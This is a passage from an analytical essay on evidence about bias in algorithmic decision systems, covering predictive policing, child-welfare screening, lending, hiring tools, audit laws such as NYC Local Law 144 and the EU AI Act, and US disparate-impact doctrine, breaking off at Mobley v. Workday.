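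The best-known simulation is in Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). They applied a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial system, to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and compared the places it would have targeted with estimates of drug use from a public health survey. Estimated drug use was similar across racial groups, but police following the algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. When Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would discover more crime in the targeted places, the algorithm predicted even more crime there.

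Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* quotes PredPol's reply that it did not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws more heavily in some neighbourhoods than in others. This is a good objection to treating the simulation as a record of what PredPol did, but PredPol also concedes here that drug data can reflect uneven enforcement. Some people also objected that PredPol used crime reports instead of arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that the Oakland data were crime reports too.

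Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler tested for racial bias in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), using arrests from an earlier trial in Los Angeles. The trial compared patrols directed by a predictive model with those directed by crime analysts (summarised in CEBCP's *Micro Places*), and randomly assigned days to one method or the other. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two methods. Officers made more arrests at the places the model chose, but those places also had more crime, and the arrest rate was no higher after adjusting for this.

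Brantingham and colleagues' trial and Lum and Isaac's simulation tested different things, although CPO Magazine's headline, *Does Predictive Policing Really Result in Biased Arrests?*, suggests that the trial answers the simulation. The trial covered burglary and car crime, which victims usually report, while the simulation covered drug crime, most of which is recorded only when police look for it. Lum and Isaac compared the software's targets with an estimate of where people used drugs, while Brantingham and colleagues compared them with human analysts' choices. If the analysts and the software both sent officers to the same minority neighbourhoods too often, the trial would have found no difference.

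The trial was also badly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The two methods alternated by day, so crimes that officers discovered under one method entered the records that both used later, and a loop would have affected both sides of the comparison. To test for one, researchers would need to assign whole districts to the software or the analysts for a year or more and keep their data separate.

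The evidence from Los Angeles suggests that, over a few months, PredPol did not make the racial mix of arrests much worse than analysts did. The simulation is still good evidence that the same kind of software can reproduce bias in drug enforcement. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020.

### Two comparisons in child protection

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone calls the county to report possible child neglect or abuse, the tool estimates the chance that the child will later enter foster care and gives a score from 1 to 20. A worker sees the score and decides whether the county should investigate.

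Two evaluations of the tool seem to contradict each other. In a 2019 evaluation for the county, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince compared outcomes before and after the tool was introduced and found that the gap between Black and white children in how often the county opened a case had narrowed. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, examined calls from August 2016 to May 2018. It calculated that the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white children in the share investigated, while the workers' actual decisions produced a gap of 9 points.

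The findings are compatible because each study compares the workers' decisions with something different. Suppose the gap had been 12 points (an invented figure) before the county had the tool. A fall to 9 points would mean that introducing the tool had narrowed the disparity, even though following it in every case would have widened the disparity to 20. The two studies also measured different stages of a case. The county's evaluation is more relevant to whether the county should have adopted the tool as it did, and the other study to whether the county could safely let the tool decide.

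The before-and-after comparison also has a weakness, because other policies and the mix of calls may have changed at the same time. A later study by Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan also reported that the tool reduced racial disparities. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped design the tool, so an independent replication would be useful, but their involvement isn't a reason to dismiss the result.

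Workers' overrides seem to have reduced the racial gap in Allegheny County, whereas differences in how judges used the advice increased it in Kentucky. Human discretion therefore does not always protect against a biased tool, and removing discretion would not generally make outcomes more equal. The effect of discretion depends largely on whether people can tell when the advice is wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a period when a technical fault caused the Allegheny tool to show some incorrect scores, and found that workers were less likely to follow these than the correct ones. The county has since rebuilt the model, so the figures for 2016 to 2018 describe an earlier version.

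### Online lenders and automated banks

Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse and colleagues compared online mortgage lenders with other lenders in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022). They studied loans guaranteed by the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which take on the risk of default and charge a fee based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Two borrowers in the same cell of that fee table present the lender with the same credit risk. If Black or Latino borrowers pay higher interest than others in the same cell, credit risk can't justify the difference.

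They did pay more, a total of over $450 million a year across the loans studied. Online lenders' disparities were similar to those of other lenders on these mortgages, but smaller on mortgages the Federal Housing Administration insured from 2009 to 2015 and on refinancing loans it insured in 2018 and 2019.

The often-cited claim that online lenders discriminate about 40% less than face-to-face lenders comes from a 2019 draft of this research, and the published version supports a more limited conclusion. Neither version shows what happens when a given lender automates, because borrowers choose their lenders and those who apply online may be more likely to compare prices. An online lender could also use software to predict who won't shop around and charge them higher rates, without involving a loan officer.

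*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024), by Sabrina Howell, Theresa Kuchler and colleagues, comes closer to the comparison needed. It examines the Paycheck Protection Program, under which US lenders made government-guaranteed loans to small businesses during the pandemic. After some traditional banks automated their processing while the programme was running, the share of their loans that went to Black-owned firms rose.

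Howell and colleagues attribute this partly to the lower cost of making small loans, which Black-owned firms were more likely to need, and partly to the removal of biased human decisions. Automation could affect ordinary lending quite differently. These lenders faced no credit risk, so their software mostly processed applications and did not have to predict who would repay.

### A correction that did not last in Amsterdam

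Amsterdam tried to remove bias from its Smart Check model before using it to pick out welfare applications that deserved closer investigation. In development, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people, although nationality was not one of its inputs. The developers reweighted the past cases it learned from, and the disparity in their tests largely disappeared.

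The city then tried the model on new applications in 2023. An investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, published in June 2025, found that Smart Check was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

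Reweighting adjusts a model to the people in its past data. If new applicants differ from them, or if caseworkers investigate new cases differently, the same weights can correct too little or too much. Some of the reversal could also have been due to chance, because a short pilot produces few wrongly flagged people in each group. Either way, the city learned from the pilot that its earlier test results did not reliably predict how the model would perform in live use. Comparing two versions of the model does not show whether Smart Check was more or less biased than the caseworkers.

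### Field experiments in hiring

Some of the most encouraging results come from hiring. In the first of two experiments on recruitment for technology jobs, reported in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2024), Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci told some applicants that AI would assess them and others that people would. The gap between women's and men's completion rates was smaller among applicants who expected AI. An analyst who looked only at completed applications would have missed this effect, because it changed who completed them.

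In the second experiment, evaluators rated applicants with or without seeing their AI scores. Evaluators who didn't see the scores rated women lower than men, but this gap closed among those who did. A tool that scored women lower might have had the opposite effect. Avery and colleagues calculated that their tool would have had to be substantially biased against women to leave fewer women among the top candidates than the process without AI.

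A larger experiment in 2025, *Voice AI in Firms* by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, changed the interview instead of the score. It randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the final decisions. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 17% higher retention after a month. Applicants were also about half as likely to report sex discrimination. That is a meaningful improvement in how they felt treated, but it does not show that the gap in offers between women and men changed.

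Bo Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020) tested software that selected candidates to interview at a technology company. Some of the candidates it favoured received an interview automatically, while recruiters decided about the others as usual. The candidates the software chose were 14% more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer. They also included more people without a referral or a degree from an elite university. These are not protected groups, so their success is only indirect evidence about race or sex.

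Cowgill argues that the software improved on the recruiters whose past decisions it learned from, rather than copying their preferences, because those recruiters were inconsistent. They generally passed over unconventional candidates but occasionally interviewed one, and the software could learn from those who did well. At a company whose recruiters had never made such exceptions, it would have had no successful unconventional candidates to learn from.

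## Who can audit deployed systems, and what required audits have found

The field experiments in hiring happened only because the companies involved agreed to them. Researchers generally need similar permission to study a hiring tool in use, which is a major reason measured outcomes are scarce.

The records are also split among vendors, employers and applicants. The vendor has the model, its training data and the scores. The employer knows whom it interviewed and hired, and how those hires performed. Only a vendor that serves several employers can follow an applicant from one employer to another. Applicants know their own race and sex but may not have told anyone, and the vendor may not be free to ask. Pymetrics's clients, for example, decided whether it could collect this information. An auditor who has only the vendor's records can calculate an impact ratio for the recommendations but can't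 tell who got a job. Records from a single employer don't show whether rejected applicants found work elsewhere.

### Access and incentives

| Auditor | What they can see | What they stand to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | Everything the company holds | Can fix problems early, but have little reason to publish bad results |
| An outside auditor the company pays | Whatever the contract allows | Needs a reputation for rigour, but also needs clients |
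| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Has a duty to enforce the law, within its budget and political priorities |
| An independent researcher | Results of outside tests, or records a company agrees to share | Gains from publishing, especially a striking result |

Auditors with the best access to a system's records often have the least incentive to report problems. Pymetrics's staff had the records to test each position separately, but the analysis they published in 2023 reported only pooled results. Many analysts pool their data, so the choice may have been innocent, but outsiders couldn't check what the pooling concealed until pymetrics shared the records.

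Regulators can demand records that a company would prefer to keep private, as New York's financial regulator did in the Apple Card case. But they usually look for breaches of a particular law and may have no reason to report a lawful disparity.

Independent researchers can test some systems without permission by submitting invented applications. Galdón-Clavell cites Casper and colleagues (2024), who argue that a rigorous audit also requires seeing how a company built the system and how its customers use it. Independent researchers can also report their findings carelessly, as in the overstated summary of the 2026 pymetrics study.

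### Two examinations of pymetrics

Outside researchers have examined pymetrics twice, with different kinds of access. The company said it adjusted every model before use to avoid adverse impact, and it funded an audit of this claim. Christo Wilson and colleagues published the results as *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). According to Bommasani and colleagues, the audit inspected seven models and found that the training process had constrained them as the company claimed. Two of the paper's eight authors, Lewis Baker and Frida Polli, also worked on pymetrics's own 2023 analysis.

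The pymetrics audit was useful because an outsider could not otherwise have confirmed how the company trained its models. But this kind of audit doesn't cover what happens once employers start using the models. Bommasani and colleagues examined the models' recommendations and found adverse impact in some positions.

The two findings are compatible. The 2021 audit covered only seven models, while the later records involved 555. A model can also satisfy a constraint on its test data but violate it among real applicants. Suppose a model recommends 70% of people who often play video games and 40% of people who don't, whatever their group. If half of each group in the test data are regular players, the model recommends 55% of both groups, and the impact ratio is 1.0. If 80% of group A's real applicants and 30% of group B's are regular players, it recommends 64% of A and 49% of B, a ratio of 0.77.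 Neither study established whether this happened at pymetrics.

Bommasani and colleagues write that pymetrics could not edit, restrict or veto their research. The data agreement, published with the paper, supports this with some qualifications. Pymetrics had 30 days to review a draft and could require the researchers to delete confidential information, which the agreement defined narrowly. It could delay publication by up to 30 more days to apply for a patent. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problems immediately and have the paper describe its efforts. None of these terms allowed the company to suppress an unfavourable impact ratio.

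Pymetrics kept control of the data. When the researchers wanted to know how applicants would have fared with other models, pymetrics ran the models for them. The agreement barred the researchers from sharing the data and required them to delete it within 24 hours of the end of the term. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, though the researchers would have kept the right to publish. Their access ended in December 2025, so another team would need a new agreement with the company to check the results.

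Few companies have an obvious reason to sign such an agreement. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, or even from asking applicants their race. They suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access, as the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 does for online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU.

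### An agency that could not examine its own software

Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, shared five years of records but lacked the information needed to explain them, because its supplier, TalentClue, treated its matching method as proprietary. Neither the agency nor Galdón-Clavell knew whether the platform looked for exact words, similar spellings or similar meanings, or how much weight it gave to each part of a profile. If TalentClue had tested its software for bias, it had not shared the results with them.

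The difference affects who can fix a disparity. Suppose an analyst searches for "waiter" and the platform returns few women. If the software matches exact words, it may have missed women who described themselves as waitresses, and the analyst could search for both terms. If it ranks people by how recently they worked, it may have ranked women returning from a career break lower, and only TalentClue could change the ranking.

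The agency itself was responsible for some of the missing information. Its analysts did not record which search terms they used or why they left someone off a shortlist, and 24% of the records did not give the candidate's gender. Better access to TalentClue's software would not have filled those gaps. A public agency could keep such records itself and, when it next buys software, require the supplier to disclose its test results.

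The terms of the funding also restricted the audit to bias and fairness. Eticas, the auditing firm where Galdón-Clavell works, had identified possible privacy risks and governance weaknesses but did not assess them in detail.

### New York City's required audits

Some governments have tried to require audits. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The law covers tools that screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

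The employer or the vendor may pay for the audit, but the auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in either company. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so Hispanic women, for example, have their own figures. The auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law does not require figures for age or disability.

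For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of everyone in the sample and compares the share of each group that scored above it. This can miss disparities among the highest scores. Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply, and half of each group score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1.0. If the employer interviews the 50 highest scorers and 40 of them are from A, the selection rates are 8% and 2%, a ratio of 0.25.

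The city does not let auditors fill gaps in the data by estimating race from names and addresses. If an employer has too few records, the auditor may use test data instead, and the published summary must explain where the data came from. An audit can therefore comply with the law without measuring what happened to any real applicant.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws still apply. An employer that doesn't have an audit or doesn't publish it can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day counts as a separate violation.

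Few audits have appeared. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The investigators could not tell how many of the 391 employers the law covered, although Galdón-Clavell describes the 5% as a share of covered employers.

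Whether an employer needs an audit depends on how much weight it gives to the software. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that New York City's rules apply only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a conclusion that someone reached by other means. An employer that gives equal weight to a software score, a phone call and a writing sample can reasonably conclude that it needs no audit. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that, according to one adviser, several clients put their audits aside after the city settled on this definition in April 2023.

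A missing audit therefore doesn't prove a breach. The employer may not use such software, may use it only for jobs elsewhere, or may rely on it too little for the law to apply. The company's website doesn't show whether one of these is true or the employer is breaking the law. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies, and if it does, they must pay for the audit and publish a result that may be embarrassing.

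This also makes the published results hard to interpret. Galdón-Clavell cites Wright and colleagues as finding that 96% of published audits reported passing ratios. No whole number out of 18 comes to 96%, so the figure is probably based on something other than the 18 employers' reports. Either way, it does not mean that 96% of hiring tools would pass. Suppose 100 employers each use one such tool, and 60 of the tools have ratios of at least 0.8. If 30 of those 60 employers publish an audit but only two of the other 40 do, then 30 of the 32 published audits, or 94%, will show a pass.

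In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, whereas the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The 17 cases are only possible breaches because the staff, like the students, had difficulty working out which companies the law covered.

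Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department also handled complaints inconsistently and did little to look for unreported violations. Waiting for complaints is a poor way to enforce this law, since applicants who never received a notice may not know that software screened them. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

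The way the ratios are calculated may also hide adverse impact, which better enforcement would not fix. The city lets a vendor give an auditor records from many employers. An employer may rely on the resulting audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge all of these records before calculating the ratios. An audit of pymetrics done this way could have reported ratios above 0.8 for every racial group while missing the adverse impact in particular positions. The city could also ask for results by position, with a minimum number of applicants to keep the ratios meaningful.

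### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies more on records that companies keep and regulators can inspect. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The company that develops such a system (the provider) must manage its risks, check the training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, design the system to keep logs, and monitor how it performs after sale. The organisation that uses the system (the deployer) must assign people to oversee it and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

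Under the Act, providers of hiring software generally assess their own compliance before putting a system on the market, so they do not need an outside auditor. The Act also does not require anyone to calculate or publish the impact ratios that New York City requires. But regulators can demand a provider's documentation and training data and, in limited circumstances, its source code, so a regulator with enough expert staff could examine far more than a New York auditor who sees only selection rates.

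The Act also deals with the shortage of group data. European privacy law restricts the use of especially sensitive information, including race, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not sex or age. Under the text adopted in 2024, a provider of a high-risk system may use such information when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including artificial or anonymised records, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, document why it needed the information, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

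This allowance could help a provider that already holds sensitive information, but it does not require applicants to supply any. It also does not help independent researchers, because the provider is not permitted to share the information with anyone else.

Nobody can yet say how well these duties work. They were due to apply to hiring systems from August 2026, but according to Galdón-Clavell, a simplification package agreed in May 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027. Under the 2024 text, most systems already on the market when the duties start will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change.

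### The end of workforce reports in the United States

On December 8, 2026, the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 to stop requiring employers to report the race and sex of their workers each year, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Ends Requirement for Employers to Report Data on Worker Race, Sex* (2026). Companies with 100 or more employees had filed these reports, known as EEO-1 forms, since 1966. The rule also ends similar reports from unions, state and local governments, and public schools.

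On the form, employers counted their workers by race and sex in each of ten job categories, from senior executives to labourers. The data typically covered more than 50 million workers at 73,000 employers, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026). The agency could publish only combined figures, which showed, for example, that women held 34.5% of executive and senior management jobs in 2023 although they were nearly half of the workforce.

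These reports were of little use for studying hiring algorithms. They counted a company's employees but not the applicants it rejected, so nobody could calculate a selection rate from them. They also did not record whether the company used screening software. Bommasani and colleagues add that the combined figures cannot show whether several employers rejected the same person.

Even a large change in hiring would alter the makeup of a company's workforce slowly. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 300 of them from group B, and replaces 100 people each year. Each year 30 people from B leave, and the company used to hire 30 others from B. It then adopts a hiring tool that cuts that number to 20. Group B's share of new hires falls by a third, but its share of the workforce falls only from 30% to 29% in the first year. Closing one branch could lower it by the same amount.

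According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), the reports were usually not enough to prove discrimination but were often among the first things investigators checked. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democrat, gave the example of a supermarket chain under investigation for failing to recruit or hire people who weren't Hispanic. Its reports showed that nearly all of its employees were Hispanic. An investigator who noticed a similar pattern at a company with automated screening could have asked for its applicant records and learned much more about the software from them.

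The commission's Republican majority argues that the reports did more harm than good. In its July proposal, in the Federal Register (2026), the majority contends that making employers classify workers by race may violate the Constitution when nobody has accused those employers of discrimination. It also argues that employers might treat people differently because of race or sex to correct an imbalance in their figures, or might wrongly assume that balanced figures mean they have obeyed the law. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the commission, told NPR that some companies had used the data to set diversity targets and rewarded managers for meeting them. The agency estimated that collecting the EEO-1 forms cost it about $3.9 million a year, and Lucas said employers spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

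Some of this criticism is fair, since balanced figures can hide discrimination and the form's broad categories could not distinguish, for example, Korean workers from Indian workers. But these are reasons to collect more detailed data or interpret it more carefully, and they do not show that investigators would do better without the data. As for misuse, a group of former Democratic commissioners and legal counsel said there was little evidence that companies routinely used the data to set quotas.

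Lucas also points out that the commission can still subpoena records during an investigation. Those records are better evidence than an EEO-1 form, but the commission has to decide whom to investigate before it can ask for them. Karla Gilbride, its general counsel under President Biden, told NPR that enforcement would become slower and less efficient without the reports. The problem may be worse for algorithms, because a rejected applicant who doesn't know software was involved is unlikely to complain about it.

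Some of the data will still be collected. California, Illinois and Massachusetts have their own reporting requirements, and the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, told the commission that many companies plan to keep collecting the information for their own compliance work. But the July proposal would also drop rules that require employers to keep some records by race and sex. An employer that stops recording applicants' race and sex will eventually be unable to calculate an impact ratio.

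New York City's Local Law 144 relies on the federal regulation on EEO-1 reports to define the groups that auditors must compare, and the July proposal would delete that regulation. The commission's vote does not repeal the city's law, but the city may need to amend the law to list the groups directly.

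## What has to be proved in discrimination law

An impact ratio alone is not enough to win a discrimination case. In the United States, a disparate-impact claim against an employer has three stages, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then try to justify the practice. If it succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that would serve the employer equally well with a smaller disparity.

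| Stage | Who must prove it | Evidence needed | What existing audits supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular practice causes a disparity | Applicant | Selection rates of real applicants, and how the employer used the tool | Some rates for recommendations, few for hiring |
| The practice is justified | Employer | A link between scores and doing the job | Almost nothing |
| A less discriminatory alternative exists | Applicant | Another model or procedure, tested on similar applicants | Almost nothing |

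### A practice that causes a disparity

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer can violate Title VII without intending to discriminate, if a requirement disproportionately excludes Black applicants and isn't related to doing the job. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case, the Court held that a plaintiff must first prove that the defendant's policy caused the disparity. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), it held that about 1.5 million women could not sue together over decisions that the company had left to local managers, because they had not shown that the managers used their discretion in a common way. The Court said that a biased test given to every applicant, by contrast, could support a single case.

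Screening software is more like the test than the managers, so applicants can usually identify it as the practice they are challenging, but it is harder to show that it affected anyone's chances. Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 42 of 100 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.70. If recruiters interview only the people it recommends, the tool is keeping members of group B out of interviews. But it has no effect on who gets interviewed if recruiters ignore it and interview half of each group.

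As an exception, the 1991 law lets a court treat a whole hiring process as one practice if applicants can show that its steps cannot be analysed separately. This could matter where the records are as incomplete as Barcelona Activa's. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer cannot defend a discriminatory test by pointing to equal results at the end of the process.

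The pymetrics study comes closest to the evidence an applicant needs at this stage because it measured adverse impact for each position, but its records don't show what recruiters did with the recommendations. An audit under New York City's Local Law 144 that pools employers' records may reveal little about the job a particular claimant wanted. Tests with invented résumés don't measure real applicants' selection rates.

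### Justifying the practice

The employer must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Title VII defines neither phrase. The Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule, describe three kinds of supporting evidence. An employer can show that people who score higher on a test do the job better, that the test samples the work itself (such as a typing test for a typist), or that the test measures a trait important for the job.

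The employer using the imaginary hiring tool would probably compare applicants' scores with their later performance. But selective labels are a problem again, because the employer has performance records only for the people it hired. If they all scored above 80, the scores may seem to predict little within that range even if they predict performance well across the full range. The performance ratings could also be biased.

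Audits rarely examine any of this. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance, and Local Law 144 does not require an auditor to check whether a tool predicts it. An audit could therefore report an impact ratio of 0.6 for a tool that the employer can justify, or 0.95 for one that predicts job performance no better than chance.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The third stage requires comparing tools. The table compares the imaginary hiring tool with an invented alternative that considers the same 200 applicants.

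| | Original tool | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended from group A | 50 (40 would do well) | 47 (37 would do well) |
| Recommended from group B | 35 (28 would do well) | 38 (31 would do well) |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Recommended in total | 85 (68 would do well) | 85 (68 would do well) |

An employer that only wants capable staff has no reason to prefer the original model to one that is about as accurate and has smaller disparities. Such alternatives plausibly exist because many models can be about equally accurate while making different mistakes. Chien and colleagues call this the Rashomon effect. They cite research in which equally accurate models had different disparities, but note that investigators lack an efficient way to search for the models with smaller disparities.

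*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes two limits on this search that Benjamin Laufer and colleagues identified. The statistical limit is that a model that discriminates less on one set of data may not do so on another. Suppose someone builds 100 models that would all select 50% of group A and 40% of group B in the long run, and tests each on a different sample of 400 people per group. The measured gaps would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. The model with the smallest measured gap would typically show a gap of about one point, but its gap in use would be 10 points. Testing that model again on new applicants would expose the error.

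The other limit is that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large version of the problem quickly. A claimant can still succeed, because they need only a less discriminatory model, not the best possible one. But an employer that has searched honestly usually can't prove that no less discriminatory model exists.

The law also rules out some alternatives. The 1991 amendments forbid employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex, so the employer couldn't lower the cut-off for group B. It could drop a penalty for career breaks or train the model on a better outcome label. Choosing the fairer of two models before anyone applies is probably safer than throwing out results afterwards. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a promotion exam after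 white firefighters had done better on it, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable.

### Estimating whether a better model exists

Claimants rarely have the company's model or its training data, and large models are expensive to build. Cen and colleagues therefore propose estimating whether a less discriminatory model exists without building it. They describe each model by its loss, a measure of prediction error, and its gap, the difference between the two groups' average scores. An alternative is better by at least δ, an amount the claimant chooses, if:

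loss(alternative) ≤ loss(contested model), and gap(alternative) < gap(contested model) − δ

The claimant needs some test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's size and of how much data the company trained it on. The claimant then trains a series of small models, penalising the gap between groups more heavily in some than in others. The best of these models trace the Pareto frontier, the curve of the lowest loss achievable at each gap. The claimant can fit a formula with seven constants to this curve and use it to predict the frontier for a model as large as the company's. This takes at least seven small models, and more would give a better estimate.

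A simplified version of the calculation holds the amount of training data constant. Suppose that, among small models with a gap of 5 points, the best one with 10,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) has a loss of 0.50, and the best one with 40,000 has a loss of 0.45. If loss at this gap follows the formula a + b/√N, where N is the number of parameters, then a is 0.40 and b is 10, so the best model with a million parameters and the same gap should have a loss of about 0.41. If the company's model is that size and has a loss of 0.43 and a gap of 12 points, a model with lower loss and less than half the gap probably exists.

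Cen and colleagues tested the method only on artificial data for 10,000 people. Their formula closely matched the results of trained models of different sizes, even after they relaxed one of its assumptions. But they did not vary the amount of training data, and they found that several sets of constants fitted about equally well but could give different predictions for a much larger model.

Cen and colleagues describe the method as conservative, because the small models that a claimant trains are rarely the best possible, so the true frontier is usually better than the estimate. That is less reassuring when the company's model is thousands of times larger than any the claimant has trained. A gap in average scores also differs from a gap in selection rates, since two groups can have the same average but different shares above the cut-off. Cen and colleagues don't know whether courts would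 accept such an estimate as proof. It may more realistically be used to persuade a judge to order the company to share more data.

### Does the doctrine suit algorithms?

The legal scholar Pauline Kim argued in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that disparate-impact doctrine is "a poor fit" for hiring decisions based on data. The difficulty is greatest at the second stage, where the employer must show that its practice is job-related. If an employer builds a model by searching for anything that correlates with its measure of good performance, the model's scores will correlate with that measure. If a correlation were enough to show that a practice is job-related, almost any such model would pass, even if nobody could explain the correlation.

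Yunsieg Kim and Jacob Eisler took the opposite view in September 2026, arguing that an algorithm is the kind of specific practice that was missing in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*. An employer must defend particular inputs and weights instead of a manager's general impression, and a claimant can test a proposed alternative by rerunning the software. They attribute the scarcity of successful cases to a lack of information, since applicants often don't know that software assessed them, and they see only their own results.

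Based on this diagnosis, they propose letting people sue after testing a system with invented applicants, as the Supreme Court has allowed in housing since 1982, and giving regulators a right to see a system's overall results by group. They would also require companies that use algorithms to report outcomes by protected group. They modeled this requirement on the EEO-1 workforce report, which the EEOC has since voted to end.

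Kim and Eisler are persuasive about the first and third stages if the employer uses a single fixed model and the claimant can test it. They are less persuasive about the second, where they expect a company that can't explain its model to have trouble justifying it. The company could show that its scores predict performance without explaining how. Pauline Kim raised the legal question of whether that is enough, which can't be answered with more data.

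### Fifteen enforcement actions

Chien and colleagues' August 2025 study gives some idea of what happens when people bring claims. They searched two legal databases, which returned 88 results with some duplicates, and then searched more widely for agency records and lower-court cases that the databases miss. They kept 15 US actions about algorithms in actual use, including complaints to regulators as well as lawsuits, and they acknowledge that the list is incomplete.

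By May 2025 at least six of the 15 had ended in settlements, some were still in progress, and some investigations, including the one into the Apple Card, had found no wrongdoing. A settlement doesn't prove that an algorithm had an unlawful disparate impact. Allstate, for example, denied that its insurance prices discriminated by race but agreed to introduce a new pricing algorithm.

One of the settlements resolved an EEOC claim that iTutor's software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60, which is disparate treatment rather than a neutral practice. The company paid $365,000. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) nevertheless reports that the agency had never started a case over an employer's use of AI. That is consistent with the iTutor case if a fixed age limit does not count as AI.

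From these cases, Chien and colleagues identify five problems that researchers could help to solve:

- Finding an equally accurate, less discriminatory algorithm. Homeowners suing State Farm asked whether another way of processing insurance claims would reduce the alleged disparity, but answering that requires a model to compare.
- Tracing bias from one score into the next. Renters in Massachusetts objected that SafeRent's tenant-screening score relied on credit histories, which are worse on average for Black and Hispanic applicants, and did not properly account for housing vouchers that guarantee rent. SafeRent settled for $2.28 million and agreed to change its software.
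- Measuring disparate impact in complex systems. Meta's housing-ad settlement required it to reduce the difference between the people eligible to see an ad and those who saw it.
- Getting information from companies. People suing Navy Federal Credit Union could cite an analysis of public mortgage records, which lenders must file by law.
- Identifying protected groups. Allstate did not record policyholders' race, so it could not notify everyone who might have been entitled to join the settlement.

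The last two support Kim and Eisler's diagnosis, but the first three would remain difficult even with full access to a company's records. (Chien and colleagues also write that *Griggs* endorsed the four-fifths rule, but the guidelines that contain it appeared seven years after that decision.)

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known pending case tests the first stage of the doctrine. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to manage job applications, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017 and that every employer rejected him.

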